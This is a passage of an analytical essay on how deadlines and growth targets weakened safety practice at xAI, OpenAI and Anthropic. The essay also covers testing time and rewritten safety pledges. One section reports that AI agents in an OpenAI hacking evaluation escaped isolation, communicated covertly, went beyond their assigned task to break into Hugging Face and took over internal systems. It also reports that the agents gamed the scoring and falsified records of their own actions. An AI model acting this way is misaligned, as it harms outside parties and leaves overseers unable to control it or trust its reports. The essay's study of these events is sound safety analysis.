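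The company then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports that by 14 January, Grok had also changed how it answered such requests. X said it would stop users from putting real people in revealing clothing where this was illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. However, the Post found that Americans could still do it in the app. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that users sometimes manipulated the chatbot into unexpected behaviour.

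xAI later advertised new safety jobs. Hiring after a scandal suggests that the company accepted that it had too few people, although Musk also said publicly that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless. Problems continued in any case. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. In July a British member of parliament, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*.

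### A usage measure or a dislike of restrictions?

Dodds presents the scandal as the direct result of Musk's drive for popularity. The evidence for this is good for the companions but weaker for the images, because "user active seconds" counted time spent conversing with Grok, and tagging it under a photograph takes very little time. A general wish to make Grok popular would explain both products better than that metric does. Musk came close to expressing such a wish in August 2025, when he posted that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS video succeed.

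Musk also objected to safeguards on principle. According to Gold's source, he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* said that to Musk "safety means censorship, in a sense". With that view, he could have wanted to remove restrictions even if they had no effect on usage.

Which safeguards were weak can help separate the two motives. A usage measure gives a company a reason to relax limits on sexual content, which attracts users, but little reason to neglect protection against weapons advice, which hardly any users want. The same former employee described "zero safety whatsoever" in both the image model and the chatbot. Devin Kim, an engineer suing xAI, says the company fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired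 for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His concerns included weapons information and discriminatory content. If these accounts are accurate, the usage measure leaves much of the neglect unexplained. Barrientos's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* reports that Kim also blames Jimmy Ba, another co-founder, for ignoring safety directives, so Musk may not have been the only leader responsible.

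Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. This shows that the scandal did not hurt the app's popularity, but the publicity came after the decisions, so it is not evidence of why leaders made them.

### Comparing the two companies

| | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Grok, 2025 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage measure | Rate of daily and weekly return | Time spent conversing |
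| Founder's reported role | Altman announced the update | Musk promoted the measure and opposed restrictions |
| Warning from staff | Testers felt the model was off | Safety teams warned of illegal images |
| First change to the product | Two days after full release | Roughly two weeks after the images began to spread |
| Problem that remained | The March version was also sycophantic | Americans could still make the images in the app |

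The warnings at X were stronger than those at OpenAI because they were repeated and concerned possible crimes, but they had less effect. OpenAI's testers had a recognised place in the launch process, even though leaders overruled them, while X's safety staff had to find someone at xAI who would listen. This is consistent with the idea that a founder's personal involvement makes objections harder to act on. But xAI was also the weaker competitor and had far fewer safety staff, and a comparison of two companies can't separate the founder's influence from other factors.

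OpenAI corrected its problem faster than xAI did, but the correction was also easier. OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, so withdrawing it protected the product's popularity, and engineers had an earlier version ready. At xAI, many users wanted the feature that caused the harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that a filter for images of children was technically possible but would slow Grok down, need more computing power and reject some harmless requests. OpenAI's change to GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, because it made ChatGPT safer but somewhat reduced engagement. That change came in August, more than three months after the company withdrew HH.

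### Records that could settle the cause

At OpenAI, the most useful document would be the record of the decision to release HH, showing who approved it, which results they saw and what reason they gave. A written comment that the testers were probably right but that the gain in daily return was too large to give up would be strong evidence that the return rate caused the decision. Records of how the company handled other updates would also help, since it had released five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year. If it had held back versions that testers disliked when usage was flat, but not when usage rose, the return rate very likely made the difference. It would also matter whether anyone's bonus or promotion depended on that rate.

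At xAI, equivalent evidence would be a message rejecting a particular filter because of its effect on user active seconds, or a test comparing time spent with and without the filter. Records of requests for more safety staff would show whether leaders had refused them and why. But if Musk had ordered engineers to remove the same restrictions before the user active seconds metric existed, that would be strong evidence against the metric being the cause.

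Some of these records probably exist. The writer Ashley St. Clair told the Post that Musk often showed her messages in which he told engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically blunt. She has sued xAI over images of her and is in a custody dispute with Musk, so the messages themselves would be better evidence than her description. Courts can order companies to hand over such documents, and may do so in Kim's lawsuit or in a class action on behalf of children. The children's law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), alleges that xAI profited from the images and advertised "Spicy Mode" as a benefit for subscribers. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, and the families' lawyers have an obvious reason to ask who approved the versions of ChatGPT used by the people who died.

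## Release deadlines, safety testing and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI learned of the problem with HH within days because users complained. Users are much less likely to notice that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so a lab has to test for that kind of danger before release. How long to test is the safety decision most vulnerable to pressure from a launch date.

### One week for GPT-4o

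OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that HH later updated, in May 2024. It was the first major model to go through the tests for catastrophic dangers in the company's Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the tests told The Washington Post anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush them to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the product before the tests began, and testers completed the tests in a single week despite complaints from employees.

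OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of its Preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests because the team had spent weeks on dry runs and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

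The fallback plan made it easier to act on a bad result, since OpenAI could reject the newer version without moving the launch. It also suggests that leaders treated the date as fixed and were willing to change the model instead. However, OpenAI did delay GPT-4o's voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

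The plan could not give people more time to think about the results, so the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that it would have little time to analyze them. The team's representative called the timing "squeezed" and recalled that afterwards, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

This is unusually direct evidence that a launch date shortened a safety test, because both sides agree that the date made the schedule tight, though they disagree about whether the tests suffered. But the accounts don't include leaders' reasons for choosing that date. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition is at least as likely a reason as a growth target. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass the tests, so it seems nobody released it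 while suspecting a catastrophic danger.

The hurry may not have been unusual. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that February, said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. Eight people, including employees and outside testers, said they had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, instead of the several months they would once have had, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months OpenAI allowed for testing GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The tests had also become less thorough and less well resourced, according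 to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

The report draws on eight sources, so it is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But outside testers know only how long they had the model, and OpenAI's staff may have been testing it for weeks before that. GPT-4 is also a demanding comparison because it was a new and much stronger model, while many later releases were updates of existing ones. Testing an update for less time is reasonable if most of the earlier results still apply, but a lab needs evidence that they do, as Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX showed.

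City AM and Investing.com connect the shorter tests with OpenAI's race against other companies. Neither mentions a target for users or revenue.

### What companies publish about testing time

A company could resolve some of this uncertainty by giving the dates of its tests in the system card. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had been testing and improving the model since August 2022, seven months before its release. In the GPT-4o system card, it wrote that outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, a period that began about two months before the launch and ended more than a month after it. The single week that the Post described seems to have covered only the Preparedness tests. Both accounts can be accurate, but they give very different impressions of how carefully OpenAI tested the model.

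OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August, nearly three months after the launch. The card could still help people judge the company's methods, but it came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch.

Google was also late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. On 2 April it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April. In it, Google says its model cards are meant to provide essential information, such as a model's known limitations and safety performance. That description doesn't mention how long testers had. Google put off a detailed technical report until the whole Gemini 2.5 series was generally available.

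Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager", Fortune reported. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". The company published a longer report in late June, and British lawmakers later accused it of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Fortune.

Google may have finished the tests on time and taken longer to write them up, so a late card doesn't prove that the tests were short. Publication is easy to postpone because a launch can go ahead without it, whereas a model that has failed a test is at least awkward to release. OpenAI had also published its card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after release, and Fortune described Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lack of penalties for late or brief cards would explain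 this pattern across all three companies better than any one founder's growth target.

### Can a shorter test be as good?

Automation can make a test much faster without reducing the number of answers checked. Ten people who each read 200 of a model's answers a day would read 120,000 in 60 working days. A program could send the model that many questions and have a second model grade the answers within a day, if the lab gave it enough chips. The lab could then repeat the test whenever engineers changed the model, which would be impractical with human readers.

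Other parts of testing are harder to speed up. Testing whether a chatbot helps beginners with a month of laboratory work takes a month. Testers looking for unknown dangers need time to learn how a model behaves, and engineers need time to fix what the testers find. If the grading model in an automated test misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, asking ten times as many questions won't correct the error.

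To estimate how many serious faults a fast test misses, a lab could give the same model to two teams, one running a fast automated test and the other a slow test with people, and keep each team's results from the other. Suppose the fast test finds 40 serious faults, the slow test finds 50, and 30 of the faults appear in both sets. The fast test found 30 of the slow test's 50 faults, or 60%. If the teams searched independently, the fast test probably found about 60% of all the serious faults, so the total is about 40/0.6, or 67. The slow test found about 75% of that total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

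In this example, the longer test would be worth running because it found 20 faults that the shorter one missed. If it had found only one or two more, and those were minor, the shorter test would be good enough. The estimate would be too low if some faults were hard for both teams to find. A lab could check for this by training a few dangerous habits into a copy of the model and seeing which test caught them. The lab would need to repeat the comparison from time to time, since a test that worked on last year's models might fail on a newer model that can detect when people are testing it.

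### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test caused harm when the models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of difficult exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which can use software tools and work for a long time without help. It had switched off many of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an environment isolated from the internet, but the agents found ways to communicate and got online.

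The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own post-mortem, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | A team noticed both |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move around OpenAI's research network | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
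| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 and 21 July | | Traced the break-in to the agents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

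Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, but it did not know who. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

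The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including some for the monitoring tool meant to detect intruders, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

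### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the post-mortem, gives three main causes.

The first is misaligned behaviour, meaning the models pursued aims their developers had not intended. Of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the exercises they discussed on the message board during the break-in were among those 198. Training had probably made this worse. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

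The second cause is a lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it used this mainly on training and on staff use of coding agents, and did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That probably overstates what monitoring would have achieved in July, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

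The third is weak escalation. The team that noticed the message board in May did not get the information to the people who needed it, and the leaders handling the security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had been communicating. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", as quoted by WIRED.

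OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about which behaviour staff must report, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped a test like the one on 27 June. In the post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but in the summary it wrote "should have triggered", which, unlike the first wording, admits a mistake.

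None of these three causes is a deadline, but OpenAI has not ruled one out. It says it is still reviewing the "process and operating practices" that shaped its response before the break-in. It also has a reason to be careful about what it admits, because Alabama's attorney general has demanded documents about the incident and 15 states have told the company to preserve its records.

### The outside investigation

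OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many did so despite recognising that the attack went beyond their assigned task.

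The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring system worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises within hours of finding each other, but they wrongly thought the scoring system would check whether they had solved the exercises honestly. Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. The researchers found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked. This weakens the case for fast automated testing, because a program that grades an agent by its records may be relying on records the agent has altered.

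METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication, and METR says the report notes every important removal. The researchers acknowledge that their wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

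The investigators' report can't confirm or rule out schedule pressure because it concentrates on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Its scope excluded the warning in May, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. The newsletter Obsolete criticises OpenAI for also keeping the investigators from examining the later takeover of OpenAI's own research systems.

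The investigation offers some evidence that more time reduces mistakes. The researchers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. On the later visits they received more complete data, and on the third they found that they had misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the messages, so a two-day investigation would have contained more mistakes.

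### What OpenAI's staff told WIRED

The clearest claim that schedules contributed to the problem comes from OpenAI employees, who told WIRED that pressure to ship products had crowded out safety work. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at the company, called for a change of culture. According to WIRED, the break-in also prompted OpenAI to re-examine its safety culture.

These employees still worked at OpenAI, so their criticism can't be dismissed as the complaints of disappointed people who left. It also agrees with what Saunders said in 2024 and what David Robinson wrote when he resigned in October 2026. But "pressure to ship" describes a general condition. It would explain the break-in better if staff could name a particular monitor or repair that a manager postponed, the manager who postponed it and the launch that took priority. Neither Barak's call for a different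 culture nor Robinson's essay identifies what causes the haste.

### Where a schedule could have made a difference

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July is the event most consistent with schedule pressure. Only two days earlier, it had opened a security incident after finding that someone or something had gained control of a shared service. A more cautious company might have kept the tests off until it understood how the agents had got in and what else they had been doing. But staff did remove the agents' access, block the route they knew about and report the flaw to the software's developer, so they may have restarted the tests because they thought they had fixed the problem. The record of who approved the restart would help to decide between these explanations, especially if it showed that someone was waiting for the results.

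A wish to avoid delay could also explain the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. But a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so on-call staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. NASA's managers reasoned similarly when they treated foam strikes as normal.

Pressure on resources explains the missing monitoring at least as well as pressure on time does. Monitors need chips, and OpenAI says it is now investing significantly more computing power in them. The amount it used before was therefore partly a choice, and its leaders had promised huge amounts of computing power to products and research. A simpler explanation is that they didn't think the danger was great enough. Greg Brockman wrote that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", as quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own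 models’ cyber skills*. Both explanations can be true, since people with a lot of urgent work have a reason to believe that a danger is small.

Several other findings can be explained without schedule pressure. The agents exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about, and a few more weeks of preparation might not have revealed them. Cheating on tests is an old problem in AI training that researchers have not solved. WIRED could not establish why the team that made the discovery in May did not pass it on. The team may have been busy, but OpenAI's new rules suggest that staff had no clear instruction to report such behaviour.

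The main model was also a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so unlike GPT-4o, it had no launch date of its own. A research deadline could still have mattered, because OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026. WIRED connects the models' persistence with the company's ambition to build agents that work around the clock. But nobody has shown that the July tests were part of the work towards that goal.

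A focus on releases may also have contributed. OpenAI says it had not extended the strong safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. In a later experiment using ExploitGym, giving a model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. OpenAI had a good reason to leave those protections off during the tests, but it then needed stronger isolation and closer monitoring. If a company organises most of its safety work around launches, a powerful model it doesn't plan to launch may get less attention than a weaker one it does. European law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company puts a model on the market.

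Similar incidents at other companies make it less convincing that OpenAI's targets alone explain what happened. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release, and WIRED reports a similar episode at Moonshot, a Chinese lab. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These companies have different leaders and goals, but they train their models in similar ways and compete with each other. The newsletter Obsolete argues that OpenAI took reckless risks because it had fallen behind Anthropic, but offers little evidence beyond the timing. Its argument also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's own agents escaped.

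Most of these failures could have happened at a lab with no growth targets. A lab's response to the first warning is more likely to depend on its schedule, because stopping a test delays everyone waiting for the results. OpenAI accepted such a delay when it slowed work on its Astra model, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

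## Written safety promises and how companies changed them

A lab can make written safety promises early, before an approaching launch date makes caution harder. Outsiders can then compare those promises with what the company did or with later versions of the promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made specific safety promises and later reinterpreted or rewritten them.

### A fifth of OpenAI's chips

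OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the Superalignment team and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, which it called "an incredibly ambitious goal". This was a stretch goal for safety backed by resources, much as defenders of high targets recommend.

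OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. The team got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget. When it asked for more between budget meetings, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions.

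The New Yorker's 2026 investigation put the team's share of computing power at about 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The estimate came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. Some researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which the company disputes.

OpenAI never told the team how it would count the 20%, and one of Kahn's sources described three possible readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023:

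| Reading of the pledge | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% a year at first, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 |

A team that received 1 to 2% in its first year got at most a tenth of what the first reading required, but was on schedule under the third. The reported figures show that the team got less support than most readers of the announcement would have expected, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, which runs until July 2027.

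The two percentages also measure different things. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's total. If OpenAI grew from 100,000 chips to a million, the promised 20,000 would be 2% of the total. A fast-growing company can therefore keep such a promise while the share of computing power it uses for safety shrinks. But growth can't explain the shortfall in the team's first year, because Kahn's sources compared what the team received with the July 2023 amount.

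In 2024 a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). OpenAI answered that it would, and that the pledge had always covered safety work throughout the company. Altman wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", as NDTV reported. OpenAI had written in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this some support. However, the pledge's stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting ordinary product testing towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to keep. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which made the pledge sound larger than it was.

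The reason for the team's shortage is less clear. According to the New Yorker, Murati told Jan Leike to stop pressing for the chips because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, the problem began with the promise itself and did not need a later growth target to cause it. One of Kahn's sources also said the team was short of chips from the start. Five others said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Ilya Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. The refusals are good evidence that leaders ranked this research below other work, but Kahn's sources did not say which projects got the chips instead.

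### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's safety promises for models that reach either of two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

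OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out this line.

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it rigorously confirms that the release has happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

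The last condition would prevent a downward spiral between companies that all followed the rule. If one lab weakened its safeguards, a second could drop to just above that level, but the first could not then cite a less careful rival to justify going lower. The rule does not bind a company that hasn't promised to follow it, and that company's carelessness could lower the minimum for everyone else.

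Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't invoke the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The group also tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leaders, who also choose the growth targets, make the final decision on safeguards.

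The exception does not let OpenAI's leaders weaken a safeguard because usage or revenue is behind plan. But a leader worried about a target has a reason to judge a rival's safeguards harshly, and OpenAI makes that judgment itself. The duty to announce the change is probably the best protection against this, since the rival and outside researchers could dispute the claim.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that system may reach the capability level the framework calls Critical. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves AI, Critical means either an agent that does research better than the best human scientists or a sustained speed-up in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The automated researcher could fall short of this threshold, since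 it need not outperform the best people. If it does reach the threshold, OpenAI would need to have the safeguards ready by March 2028 or be willing to miss its target.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules again before any model reached Critical capability. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way because the Astra model had come close to the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, covers tighter security for research systems and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power.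 Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

A company knows most about a danger when the danger is near, so that can be a sensible time to write detailed rules. Strict rules are also most disruptive then, because they could delay the release of a finished or nearly finished model.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

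A framework also depends on the staff who gather the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The OECD's description of the team as disbanded is also in dispute.

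Both sides agree on much of the arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams are now each responsible for a separate area, such as biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team for about five months, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

The argument for spreading the work is that colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. Specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier and can fix them more easily. Other companies have reorganised their security staff this way and considered it an improvement.

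The argument against this arrangement is that nobody may assess all the risks together, so two groups could each miss a danger that combines hacking with self-improvement. It also becomes harder to hold anyone responsible. The Next Web raised the concern that people inside the teams that ship products now decide whether to raise an alarm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this concern if managers reward those teams mainly for growth. The specialists would keep some independence, wherever they sit, if Jain rather than a product manager decides their pay and promotion.

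OpenAI called the change streamlining. The company was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. That may have influenced the reorganisation, but The Next Web offers no evidence that anyone considered catastrophic-risk testing a side quest. OpenAI slowed Astra days later, so it could still act on a warning after the reorganisation.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

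Anthropic made the firmest promise of any lab discussed here. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It kept the commitment in later versions, though it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

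If a company's rules forbid launching without a safeguard, an ambitious launch date gives engineers a reason to finish the safeguard quickly, so pursuing growth also advances safety. Anthropic (2026) reports that this happened with its filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it improved to comply with its own policy.

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most capable models, its promise to delay now depends on its rivals:

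| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead and no rival is close | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| Some close rival is careless | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |

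A lab would feel the most pressure to cut corners in a tight race with at least one careless competitor, and the promise no longer covers that situation.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some circumstances independent experts must review a version with little or no redaction. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. It promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. The goals are "not hard commitments", so missing one doesn't block a launch. The policy still includes a firm promise to maintain or improve Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

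Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so the results are no longer clear. Stronger models may be available before a longer laboratory study ends. Governments have been slower to act than Anthropic hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

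These difficulties alone wouldn't justify dropping the pause, because a promise to pause was meant for labs that can't tell whether their model is dangerous or can't protect it from theft. Anthropic therefore also argues that if careful developers stop while competitors continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research.

That argument assumes that losing Anthropic's research and influence would do more harm than its own unprotected models would, and that a pause would persuade few rivals or governments to follow. Both assumptions are plausible but hard to check. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule because of what it expected rivals to do. Anthropic doesn't mention revenue among its reasons, but few companies would, and the change suits a company whose revenue is growing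 extremely fast and for which a pause would be very expensive.

In an earlier revision, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It first applied that standard to a model the same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping them, and that only a few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but an outside regulator would have been better placed to accept it than a company about to face the requirement.

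Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process gives people other than the founders a formal say. The July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions after February. A promise that a company can rewrite several times a year offers limited protection against its own ambitions, though frequent revision isn't a sign of bad faith in such a fast-moving field.

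### Oversight that exists but has little influence

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), the business researcher Victor Frimpong defines "ethics suppression" as having formal ethical oversight that has little practical effect. It differs from ethics washing, where a company uses ethical language mainly to look responsible. Under ethics suppression, reviewers may do sincere work but lack the time or power to change the company's decisions.

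Frimpong identifies five mechanisms:

- Reduced escalation capacity. Reviewers can give advice, but they can't challenge or change a decision.
- Temporal compression. Faster development leaves less time for review, so staff follow the procedure without examining the substance.
- Strategic prioritisation. Leaders put speed and technical advantage ahead of ethical concerns.
- Organisational fragmentation. Responsibility is spread over so many teams that nobody clearly holds it.
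- Visibility without authority. The company publicises its oversight but gives it little influence over decisions.

Several episodes at OpenAI match items on this list. The single week of Preparedness tests for GPT-4o looks like temporal compression, and the dispute over the Preparedness team is partly about whether fragmentation has occurred. The alignment team had visibility without authority, since it was well publicised but couldn't get chips.

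Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work. Google is the main example of fragmented oversight, with responsibility divided among engineering, policy, legal, product and research staff. Frimpong found that oversight at Meta tended to respond to problems after a release instead of preventing them. Frimpong concludes that competition weakened ethical oversight at all four companies, though none of them openly rejected ethics.

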